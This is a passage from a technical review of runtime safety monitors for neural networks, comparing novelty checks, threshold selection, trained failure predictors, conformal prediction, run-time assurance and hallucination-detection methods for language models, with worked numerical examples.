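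Another option is to keep the confidence and novelty scores separate and accept an input only if it passes a threshold on each. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested this on the OpenOOD benchmarks in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. Adding a novelty score to maximum softmax clearly helped when the novel images were very different from the training data, but only marginally when they were similar. Their measure was the best F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) over all pairs of thresholds. Adding a second score cannot lower this measure, because the second threshold can always be set to accept everything. They also used the labels of the test images to choose the best pair, so a deployed system would probably gain less.

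Multiplying confidence by the input density could in principle improve on confidence alone. The risk-coverage test by Aldomà and colleagues showed this using the true density, which no deployed system has. Even a perfect novelty check would not have been enough in that test. Rejecting every house number would raise accuracy on the accepted images from about 54% to only about 68%, because the networks got almost a third of the familiar photographs wrong, and removing those errors requires confidence as well.

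A low product of the two scores also doesn't show whether the input is unfamiliar or its label is uncertain, as Aldomà and colleagues acknowledge. An operator may need to know which, because an unfamiliar input could call for inspecting the sensor and an ambiguous one for taking a second photograph. Setting a separate threshold for each score preserves this information.

### What happens when novel inputs are rare

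When novel inputs are rare, most of the inputs a novelty check flags are familiar. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 inputs are novel, a check that flags 90% of novel inputs and 5% of familiar ones flags 50,850 in total, of which only 900 (1.8%) are novel.

Some of the other alarms may still prevent errors. Suppose the network is right on 95% of familiar inputs and wrong on all the novel ones, which makes 50,950 errors in total. Assume that the novelty check flags right and wrong familiar predictions equally often, as the residual roughly did in the experiment by Xia and Bouganis. For comparison, take a confidence threshold that also rejects 5% of right answers and catches 48% of familiar errors and 57% of novel inputs, about the rates they measured for maximum softmax. The approximate results are:

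| | Novelty check | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected | 47,450 | 47,450 |
| Familiar errors caught | 2,500 | 23,980 |
| Novel inputs caught | 900 | 570 |
| Total alarms | 50,850 | 72,000 |
| Share of alarms that prevent an error | 6.7% | 34% |

Confidence catches about seven times as many errors for the same number of rejected right answers, although it misses more of the novel inputs. At these rates, the two monitors would catch the same number of errors if about 6% of inputs were novel. If 20% were novel, a common proportion in experiments, the novelty check would catch 76% of all errors and confidence about 56%. A monitor can therefore do better on a benchmark with many novel images but catch far fewer errors in use, when novel inputs are rarer.

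Some errors also do more harm than others. Xia and Bouganis account for this by weighting accepted errors on familiar inputs separately from accepted novel inputs. With one novel input in a thousand, the novelty check in the example prevents more harm than confidence does only if an error on a novel input is at least 65 times as harmful as one on a familiar input. That could be true of a vehicle that occasionally mistakes one animal for another but could also fail to recognize an overturned truck. An engineer who wants to justify a novelty check by the errors it prevents therefore needs to estimate how often novel inputs occur and how much harm errors on them cause.

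### Choosing a threshold without knowing the threat

The arithmetic assumes that the engineer has already found a suitable threshold. Guérin and colleagues gave most of their monitors the threshold with the best F1 score and left open how to find one in practice. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, studied this with 24 monitors (four scores on two networks for each of three datasets) and the same nine kinds of threat per dataset. The aim was to reject wrong predictions. They chose thresholds using four sets of data:

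- familiar images only
- familiar images and examples of the threat that the monitor would face
- familiar images and examples of the eight other threats
- familiar images and examples of all nine threats

An engineer can set a threshold for catching wrong predictions using only familiar images, because the network misclassifies some of them. Those images include no novel examples, so when setting a threshold for novelty, the engineer can only choose how often familiar images are wrongly flagged as novel.

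The result also depends on which metric the threshold is chosen to maximize. Dang and colleagues first used the F1 score, but in 116 of 864 experiments the chosen threshold rejected every test image. This can happen when most of the tuning examples are wrong predictions. If 90% of them are wrong, a monitor that rejects everything has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.95.

They then tried two remedies. One was to balance the numbers of right and wrong predictions before computing F1. The other was to maximize the g-mean:

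g-mean = √(share of wrong predictions rejected × share of right predictions accepted)

A monitor that rejects everything has a g-mean of zero. One that rejects 80% of wrong predictions and accepts 90% of right ones has a g-mean of 0.85. In the experiments, using balanced F1 caught more wrong predictions, while using the g-mean rejected fewer right ones.

Thresholds chosen with examples of the actual threat worked best. Adding examples of the other eight threats made the thresholds worse, and including the actual threat alongside those eight made no significant difference. When the threat is unknown, Dang and colleagues recommend using familiar images alone and maximizing the g-mean. This did better on the g-mean than adding other threats and using balanced F1, and the two approaches did not differ significantly on F1.

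One example suggests why a threshold chosen for a broad collection of threats can work poorly for a particular attack. The other threats ranged from obvious changes that the network still classified correctly to nearly invisible attacks that caused errors. The scores of right and wrong predictions therefore spread over a wide range, and the best threshold for the collection worked poorly for the attack the monitor faced.

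A high AUROC shows only that a good threshold may exist, and an engineer still has to choose one. In these results, the usual convention of setting the threshold to accept 95% of right predictions gave lower F1 and g-mean scores than choosing the threshold that maximized the g-mean. But the g-mean gives equal weight to the share of errors caught and the share of right predictions accepted, even if right predictions are far more common than wrong ones. If 5% of predictions are wrong, a monitor that catches 80% of the errors and accepts 90% of the right predictions raises 95 false alarms for every 40 errors it catches. If each alarm stops a machine, an engineer may prefer a threshold that misses more errors but raises fewer false alarms.

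## What can be used instead of a novelty check?

Most of the monitors compared so far compute a score from a fixed formula. An engineer can instead train a monitor on examples of the network's mistakes, or accept that the network will make some mistakes and prevent them from causing harm.

### Training a monitor on the network's mistakes

An object detector is a network that draws boxes around the objects it finds in a picture. If it misses a pedestrian, it draws no box, so there is no confidence score for that pedestrian that a monitor could check. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, proposed a monitor (KGFP) that predicts such misses. It works as follows:

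1. Run the detector, YOLOv8, on photographs in which human annotators have marked every person. Label a photograph "unsafe" if the detector misses at least one person and "safe" otherwise.
2. Collect the detector's features for each photograph, along with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network that learned from unlabeled pictures.
3. Train a small additional network to convert each of the two sets of features into a list of 64 numbers. Training makes the two lists point in similar directions for safe photographs and in different directions for unsafe ones. YOLOv8 and DINO stay unchanged.
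4. For a new image, compute the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Reject the image if the cosine is below a threshold.

Zimmermann and colleagues trained KGFP on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and set the threshold to give false alarms on 5% of safe photographs. They compared it with novelty checks on the detector's features. The table shows the percentage of people that the detector found in the images each monitor accepted:

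| Monitor | Familiar photographs | Bad weather | Sketches | Average of six novel sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 66.1 | 24.9 | 29.1 |
| Nearest neighbor | 65.1 | 68.3 | 32.7 | 32.8 |
| ViM | 65.5 | 67.3 | 34.1 | 32.4 |
| KGFP | 84.5 | 71.4 | 29.5 | 34.2 |

On familiar photographs, the novelty checks were barely better than no monitor, because the people the detector missed were mostly in ordinary pictures. KGFP reduced the share of people missed from 35.7% to 15.5%. It had an advantage in this comparison because it trained on labeled failures, while the novelty checks used only safe photographs. A classifier with the same labels but only DINO's features reached 69.1%. Replacing KGFP's angle with an ordinary classifier at the output gave 83.7%, so most of the gain comes from combining the labels with both sets of features.

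KGFP's advantage nearly disappeared on novel images. The detailed results show an average of 34.2%, only 1.4 points above nearest-neighbor distance, although the paper's conclusion gives 85% for these images as well. KGFP was still better at ranking safe images above unsafe ones, with an average AUROC of 0.80 compared with 0.69.

Zimmermann and colleagues expected KGFP to reject unfamiliar images by default, but it did not reliably reject the images that the detector could not handle. The detector missed two-thirds of the people in the images that KGFP accepted. KGFP would reject almost all unfamiliar images if the network's outputs for them were random, because the cosine between two random lists of 64 numbers is usually close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.125, and would almost never reach the threshold of 0.843. But a trained network's output for a novel image is not random,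 and feature collapse shows that it can closely resemble the output for a familiar one.

The choice of labels also limits what such a monitor can detect. A photograph of an overturned truck with nobody in view counts as safe, because the detector has missed no person. KGFP must also run DINO on every image, which takes considerable extra computation.

An earlier method labels images by the classifier's usual training loss. In *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring*, Scholz, Hauer and colleagues (2022) tested it on German traffic signs. They held back 20% of the training images, ran the classifier on them and trained a second network to recognize the images with a high loss.

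A wrong answer always has a loss above 0.69, because the correct label must have a probability below 0.5. But the second network learned poorly when the threshold was close to that value, since too few images exceeded it. Scholz and colleagues therefore used 0.005 for the traffic signs, which labels an image as risky whenever the correct sign gets a probability below 99.5%. They compared the result with a simple rule that rejects predictions with a softmax confidence below 0.8:

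| | Trained monitor | Softmax threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors caught | 77.9% | 76.0% |
| Share of inputs rejected | 44.7% | 14.8% |
| Error rate among accepted inputs | 3.8% | 2.7% |

Without a monitor, the classifier got 9.5% of the signs wrong. The trained monitor caught slightly more errors than the softmax threshold but rejected three times as many inputs, including every image of three rare signs. But it also caught some errors the classifier made with high confidence, all of which the softmax threshold misses by design.

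Both methods assume that future failures will resemble those in the monitor's training data. If that data contains no airplanes, nothing in training penalizes the monitor for accepting one.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate. It needs calibration data, which are labeled examples that the network did not train on. Suppose the chosen rate is 80% and there are nine calibration photographs of cats and dogs. The procedure is:

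1. Give each photograph a score of 1 minus the probability of its correct label. Suppose the scores are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90.
2. For n photographs, take the score at position 0.8 × (n + 1), rounded up. Here that is the eighth score, 0.60.
3. For a new photograph, include every label whose score would be at most 0.60, which means a probability of at least 0.40.

If the network gives cat a probability of 0.88 and dog 0.12, the set is {cat}. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the set is {cat, dog}.

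*Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a short argument for the guarantee. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten possible ranks. In eight of the ten cases, it is no higher than the eighth-lowest calibration score, so the set contains the correct label at least 80% of the time. The argument assumes nothing about how the network works or how good it is.

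It does require exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new photograph with any calibration photograph would not change their joint probability. Night photographs break this condition if the network tends to give their correct labels lower probabilities. If half of them have a score above 0.60, their coverage (the share of sets that contain the correct label) is only 50%, and the drop can't be detected from the sets alone. A photograph of an airplane that the network labels a cat with probability 0.99 gets the set {cat}, the same set that a photograph of a real cat would get.

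*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves that coverage cannot fall by more than the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment data, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If 30% of deployment inputs are airplanes and the rest are unchanged, the distance is 0.3, so the bound allows coverage to fall from 80% to 50%. It would actually fall to 56%, because the sets are right for 80% of the remaining inputs and none of the airplanes. But estimating this distance without the densities of both distributions is impractical, as *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out. Checking whether the guarantee still holds is therefore much the same problem as designing a novelty check.

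Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only on average. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that a system can reach 90% coverage by covering every familiar input and failing systematically on unfamiliar ones. This would happen if 10% of inputs were airplanes.

In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) tested conformal prediction on networks that detect tumors in tissue samples. Coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the correct label, met the target for new images from the three clinics that supplied the training data, but not for images from two other clinics. It recovered after they recalibrated with 1,000 labeled images from the new clinics. They also point out that with only two possible labels, a set containing both gives a doctor no information.

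The same shift can reduce coverage by very different amounts. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on data from before February 2020, calibrated them on the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic and tested them on later data. The target coverage was 90%, and coverage fell by between 0.1 and 77.1 percentage points. Standard tests for distribution shift raised an alarm on all eight tasks, but the strength of the alarm was almost unrelated to the loss of coverage. The models were boosted decision trees rather than neural networks, but the result shows that an alarm about shift does not necessarily indicate how much harm the shift will do.

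Adjusting the threshold can restore some coverage without labels from the new setting. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) does this by using the network's own predictions on the new data as provisional labels. The method reduced the loss of coverage on standard image datasets but produced larger prediction sets. It assumes that the shift stays within a known limit.

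### Rules about conditions and change over time

Many safety monitors apply simple rules to measurements such as light level, speed and sensor health. The rules describe the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work. An engineer can set the limits by testing the network under increasingly difficult conditions. For example, Guérin and colleagues found that accuracy stayed just above 80% at the smallest increase in brightness they tested. If a system needs 80% accuracy, its monitor could accept that increase and reject the larger ones.

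A brightness rule is easy to verify and doesn't depend on the network's features, but it would accept a well-lit photograph of an airplane from a working camera. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, report that traditional image-processing checks are good at detecting sensor defects and changes in light or weather but miss new classes. They conclude that monitoring the input works if the engineer has clearly defined the operating conditions and the network is reliable under all of them.

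Failures of the second requirement can be easy to miss. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann (2024) examined the training data for a network that guides an aircraft along a runway. The data covered normal runs from one end of the runway but none in which the aircraft joined it halfway. Such a run would pass rules about weather and speed, even though the network had not been trained for it.

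Other rules check whether measurements change plausibly over time. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues give examples for aircraft in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*. One rule requires that average altitude change by no more than five meters from one second to the next. Another requires the system to track a possible landing site for three seconds before treating it as an alternative.

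Rules like these work best when errors are brief. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of video frames. If the misses are independent, it will miss the same pedestrian in five consecutive frames only once in 100,000 cases, so a monitor could catch most misses by flagging pedestrians who disappear and reappear. But if the pedestrian is wearing an unfamiliar costume, the detector may miss them in every frame. The monitor can't catch this error because the detector's output is consistent from frame to frame.

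It is unclear how often such monitors work in practice. Ferreira and colleagues found that studies of detection methods use different tests and reach conflicting results, so they drew no firm conclusions about which methods are effective.

### An independent second channel

A second channel can compute the same quantity in a different way, and a large disagreement between the two indicates that one is wrong. For example, Schirmer and colleagues suggest comparing an aircraft's change in velocity over one second with the total of its accelerometer readings. A disagreement does not show which channel has failed, so the system then needs a third channel or a safe default.

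This method assumes that the channels rarely fail together. If two cameras each fail once in 1,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a million hours. If fog also disables both cameras once in 10,000 hours, joint failures become about 100 times as common.

Two neural networks trained on the same data make poor independent channels, because a novel input can mislead both in the same way, as it can the members of an ensemble. A channel that uses a different kind of sensor or a different method is more likely to fail on different inputs. For example, *Certified Control* (2021) describes how the Boeing 777 runs a complex flight controller alongside a second one based on the simpler design of the older 747.

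Networks with different weaknesses can still be useful if a system switches between them. He and Schumann studied two networks for the runway task. One had a slight bias on one side of the centerline, while the other did better there but made large errors far out on the opposite side. Their system switches to the network that testing has shown to be reliable in the current situation, or to a simple fallback if neither is.

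### Run-time assurance

One alternative is run-time assurance, in which a simple, verified controller takes over from a complex one, such as a neural network, when the system approaches a safety boundary. The network may still make mistakes, but the system limits their consequences. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and set of brakes so the instructor can take control before the learner causes a crash.

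In the standard design, called the Simplex architecture, engineers define a region of safe states. *Certified Control* explains that they also define a smaller recovery region inside it, from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. The system has to switch to the simple controller before it leaves the recovery region. The simple controller doesn't have to do everything the network does, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental. For an aircraft on the ground, the simple controller may only need to brake.

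Suppose an aircraft is taxiing at 10 meters per second and can brake at 2 meters per second squared. Its stopping distance is

distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration) = 100 / 4 = 25 meters

If the aircraft is heading 6 degrees away from the centerline, it will move another 2.6 meters sideways while stopping. If it must stay within 8 meters of the centerline, the monitor has to command a stop before the aircraft is 5.4 meters off. At half the speed, the stopping distance is 6.25 meters and the sideways movement is 0.65 meters, so the aircraft can go 7.35 meters off before it has to brake.

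Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a demonstration of this approach on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. A neural network estimated the aircraft's position relative to the centerline from camera images, and a controller used the estimate to steer. Three monitors estimated the same position without the network:

- The GPS monitor added up velocity measurements from satellite navigation.
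- The vision monitor found the centerline with conventional edge and pattern detection.
- The inertial monitor added up acceleration measurements and served as a backup when the other two were unavailable.

The inertial monitor was the last choice because small errors in acceleration accumulate. A constant error of 0.01 meters per second squared would shift the estimated position by 18 meters after one minute. The system therefore started the monitor from the best available GPS or vision estimate.

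A selector continually chose the monitor with the highest confidence. Another component used that monitor's position estimate and the predicted stopping point to command normal speed, slow speed or a halt. Slowing down gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which reduced unnecessary stops on the runway. The team generated both components from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct.

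To simulate a dangerous defect, the team trained the network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. With run-time assurance on, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. They also intervened when a network trained only on afternoon images ran at noon. The demonstration consisted of individual runs, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it would fail.

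The evidence is stronger where engineers can prove that the system is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) applied run-time checks to neural networks controlling groups of simulated F-16 aircraft. The networks sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the method provably prevented collisions. Engineers don't have to verify the backup controller in advance, because the system checks the backup's planned commands during operation. Such a proof still depends on accurate measurements and an accurate model of the aircraft.

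Run-time assurance can miss a novel input that does not affect the quantities it monitors. If someone leaves a truck on the runway, the aircraft could follow the centerline perfectly and still hit the truck. An additional monitor could look for obstacles, but that may require the kind of perception that made a neural network necessary. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an emergency braking system that should stop for pedestrians but only slow down for moving vehicles. A laser can measure the distance to an object but cannot reliably distinguish a pedestrian from a vehicle. Stopping for everything would be safe in most situations, but the car would stop so often that it would hardly be usable.

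The method also needs a safe state that the system can always reach. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight needs a backup controller that can keep it flying.

### Training to make fewer mistakes

A network that handles unfamiliar conditions such as fog well has less need for a novelty check. Engineers can improve generalization by training on more varied data or by searching for conditions that cause failures and adding examples of them. Fremont and colleagues (2020) took the second approach in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. They used simulated runs to find failures in Boeing's experimental taxiing network, then retrained it.

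Better generalization can make a novelty check less useful. In the earlier example, rejecting 100 night photographs prevented 20 errors and discarded 80 right answers. If further training raises the classifier's accuracy at night to 95%, the same check prevents only 5 errors and discards 95 right answers. The engineer could then reasonably treat night as a familiar condition.

However, special training methods are not reliably better than ordinary training. Lee cites Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), who found that methods designed to generalize to new settings often failed to improve on ordinary training under realistic shifts. In Lee's own experiment, retraining recovered about 19 percentage points of lost coverage, but this result came from a single run and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Better generalization also cannot help with inputs that have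 no correct label, such as the airplane.

### Which methods replace a novelty check?

Run-time assurance can replace a novelty check if engineers can measure the danger without the network and a safe fallback is always available. The taxiing system, for example, could stop the aircraft from leaving the runway without recognizing afternoon light as unfamiliar. An independent second channel can also replace a novelty check if it works on the inputs that mislead the network. Better training can replace one for covariate shifts that engineers have tested, but not for new classes.

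Failure predictors, conformal prediction and consistency rules work better alongside a novelty check than in place of one. They can catch errors on familiar inputs that a novelty check would accept, but each can fail without warning on a new kind of input. An engineer could use a novelty check to reject unfamiliar inputs and apply conformal prediction to the rest. The calibration data would have to pass through the same check for the conformal guarantee to apply, because filtering changes the distribution.

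Some alternatives contain a novelty check under another name. For example, an operating-condition monitor is a novelty check on light level if its limits come from the range of light levels in the training data. In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos describes "conformal anomaly detection", which applies the conformal ranking to a novelty score, such as an autoencoder's reconstruction error. If only one of 99 calibration images scores at least as high as a new image, the new image ranks in the top 2 of 100, and a system that allows 5% false alarms would reject it.

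Cofer's taxiing system had a fourth monitor, the "confidence monitor", which checked whether the camera images resembled the network's training data. It was meant to help the aircraft resume normal taxiing after a temporary slowdown or halt, while the position monitors were meant to keep it on the runway. In a later presentation, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Cofer lists out-of-distribution monitoring and run-time assurance as separate tools for making neural networks safe enough for aircraft.

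## Do large language models need novelty checks?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a softmax probability, which is the same kind of prediction the cat and dog classifier makes.

An explicit novelty check can rarely compare a prompt with a language model's training data, because the training text is vast and most developers do not publish it. The model's output is also open-ended, so the right answer cannot be missing from a fixed list of labels. The model can write "I don't know", an option the cat and dog classifier lacked, but this helps only if it does so at the right times.

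### Unfamiliar facts, tasks and inputs

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to answer doctors' questions. A doctor asks for the dose of a drug that regulators approved last week. The wording is ordinary, but the fact is missing from the training data. Another doctor pastes in a triage scheme that the hospital invented yesterday and asks the model to apply it. The prompt supplies the facts, but the task is unfamiliar. A third doctor uploads raw readings from a new type of monitor, which is an unfamiliar kind of input.

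The drug question resembles semantic shift, because the model cannot answer it reliably from memory. The other two are closer to covariate shift. They have correct answers that the model may well find, so rejecting every such request could discard many right answers. But a check on the prompt's general content would probably accept the drug question, because it differs from thousands of familiar ones by a single name, and reject the monitor readings, because they look like nothing else.

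A language model can also estimate the density of its own input, because it predicts each token from the ones before it:

p(x) = p(first token) × p(second token | first) × p(third token | first two) × …

Using a language model's probability for a text as a novelty check has weaknesses much like those of the image models that gave plain pictures a high density. A page that repeats one sentence gets a high probability, and a typing error lowers the probability of a routine question.

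The hospital could instead compare new questions with the ones it used to test the model. If it tested the model on 5,000 questions, it could store their features and flag any new question whose features are far from all of them. A flag would mean the hospital has no evidence of how well the model answers such questions, though the model might still be able to answer them.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

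A language model's simplest estimate of its own uncertainty is the probability it assigns to the tokens in its answer. This works fairly well for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) tested it on medical licensing exams. Token probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.82 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models. The entropy of the probabilities did equally well. On Llama 3.1 70B, perplexity, which averages over the tokens of an answer, did worse than token probability (0.77 compared with 0.84).

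These results say little about novelty. Exam questions follow a standard format, and outsiders cannot check whether the developers trained on them.

Another option is to ask the model to state its confidence. This needs no access to probabilities and can cover a whole answer instead of a single token. But the stated confidence is generated text and isn't guaranteed to match the model's accuracy. If the model writes "90%" after every answer, a monitor can't use that number to rank the answers.

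Token probabilities can also overstate uncertainty in free text, because the same answer can be worded in several ways. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and writes "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital is Paris", each with a probability of one third. The entropy over these wordings is 1.58 bits, even though the model always gives the same answer.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy removes this effect by measuring uncertainty over meanings instead of wordings. *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of methods for detecting hallucinations (fluent statements that are false or unsupported), describes the usual procedure:

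1. Ask the model the same question K times, choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second, smaller model judges whether one answer implies another, and two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. Compute each group's share of the answers, p₁ to p_M.
4. Compute the entropy of the shares, H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ.

For example, suppose we ask a model ten times where a little-known composer was born. Five answers give Graz, three give Linz and two give Vienna, in various wordings, so the semantic entropy is 1.49 bits. If we ask ten times for the capital of France and get ten different sentences that all name Paris, the semantic entropy is zero. Entropy computed over the sentences would be 3.32 bits, which would wrongly make Paris look like the more doubtful answer.

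Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). Averaged over five datasets, it predicted mistakes much better than ordinary entropy did. It also led to higher accuracy when a system used it to decide which questions to refuse.

The main drawback is the extra computation. Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as sampling one, and comparing every pair in both directions takes 90 more judgments. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the computation with a Bayesian estimator. The grouping also depends on the second model, so two systems that both report semantic entropy may calculate it differently. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a shared benchmark, had to replace the usual second model for technical reasons.

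High semantic entropy doesn't always indicate a mistake. If we ask a model to name a city in Austria, ten samples may produce Graz, Linz and Vienna, all of which are correct. Semantic entropy cannot distinguish a question with many correct answers from one that the model cannot answer.

### Why consistent errors escape

Semantic entropy targets confabulations, which are made-up answers that tend to change from one sample to the next. It misses false answers that stay the same. If nine of ten answers give the same birthplace and one gives another, the semantic entropy is 0.47 bits, whether the nine are right or wrong. Either way, the model looks far more reliable than it did about the composer.

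*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes semantic entropy as a function of the model's output distribution alone. SelfCheck-Prompt, which checks whether repeated answers support one another, also depends only on that distribution. Neither method can distinguish a true answer from a false one if the model produces both with the same consistency. More samples would not help, because they only measure the same distribution more precisely.

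A model could make a consistent error because its training text repeated a popular misconception, or because the fact in question is unfamiliar. For example, a model asked about an invented athlete might name the most common sport every time, and the agreement between its answers would hide that it was guessing.

### Familiarity signals inside the model

A name's unfamiliarity may be detectable in a model's internal activations even when it isn't apparent from the model's answers. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) looked for signs of this in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few active units out of many. Individual units often correspond to recognizable concepts.

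They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each unit, they then computed

separation = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

For instance, a unit that responds to 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones scores 0.75. Reversing the subtraction finds units that respond to known names. Some units scored highly for all four types of name, and the best were in the middle layers. One responded to the made-up player "Wilson Brown" and to the misspelling "Michael Joordan", while another responded to "Michael Jordan".

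These units also affect what the model writes. When Ferrando and colleagues activated the unknown-name unit in the smaller Gemma model, the model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing the unit's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The autoencoders came from the base model, before it was trained to act as a chatbot, so the later training probably reused an existing signal.

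*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model wrote "pickleball" when it was simply continuing a sentence about the sport played by "Michael Batkin", an unknown name. When a user asked in a chat which sport he played, it apologized and said it could not find a record of him.

The researchers found a group of "can't answer" units that appear to be active by default in any chat. An unfamiliar name activates them further. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known-name" units that suppress them, which lets the model answer. To test this explanation, the researchers activated the known-name units during the Batkin question, and the model named a seemingly random sport.

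The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Several known-name units were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" units. When the researchers suppressed the known-name units strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined to name a paper by the less famous Josh Batson, without any intervention.

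This account is incomplete. The interventions had to be much stronger than the natural activations, and activating the unfamiliar-name units did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are successes.

### Is this a learned novelty check?

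In some ways it is. The familiarity units respond to the name in the question before the model has written any of its answer. Ferrando and colleagues also tried 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name units responded to these more often and the known-name units less often, as a novelty check should. (Some titles may have overlapped with older text.)

But the units may track whether the model can recall facts about a name rather than whether the name was in its training data. Ferrando and colleagues sorted names by the model's answers, so a name that appeared once in the training text could easily count as unknown. Recall is arguably more useful for a user to track, since a fact that was in the training data but that the model cannot recall is as risky as one that was never there. A signal that tracks recall is closer to failure detection than to novelty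 detection.

The signal also depends on the model it should protect. In the Karpathy example, recognition of his name both suggested a plausible paper and suppressed the refusal. Engineers cannot adjust the threshold for refusing without access to the activations, which companies usually do not provide for their commercial models. With an open model, they could read the units directly and build an explicit check from them. This check would cover names, but the experiments do not show that similar units exist for unfamiliar tasks or inputs.

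### How often do models guess?

A model needs an incentive to use its internal signals. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, guessing never lowers the score. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that such tests encourage models to guess, and its own test subtracts a point for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) points on average, so answering is worthwhile only if p is above 0.5. If a doctor asks about a dose, and a wrong dose would do nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only if p is above 0.9.

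The test comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It asks for short, exact facts in fields such as law, health and engineering. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. The models cannot search for information, and the test measures how often they guess as

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + refusals)

Artificial Analysis calls this the hallucination rate. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20. Its hallucination rate is 50%, although only 20% of all its responses are wrong.

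The rate differs greatly between leading models. In November 2026 it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The table adds Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest overall score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published scores, and the last column leaves out partly right answers.

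| Model | Right answers per 100 questions | Guessing rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | about 57% | about 12 | about 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | 50% | about 17 | about 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 11% | about 5 | about 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 4% | about 2 | about 4% |

Fable 5.2 has a higher guessing rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. Its rate also covers only the 21 in 100 questions it did not answer correctly, which may be harder on average than the 52 that Argon did not get right.

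A low guessing rate doesn't show that a model is knowledgeable or that it refuses the right questions. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, and a model that refused everything would have a rate of zero. If a model declines a question it could have answered, its accuracy falls, but its guessing rate doesn't reflect the mistake. The rate doesn't measure novelty either, since a model may have seen a fact in training and failed to retain it. The test also leaves out unfamiliar tasks and inputs, and a model that can look things up may guess less.

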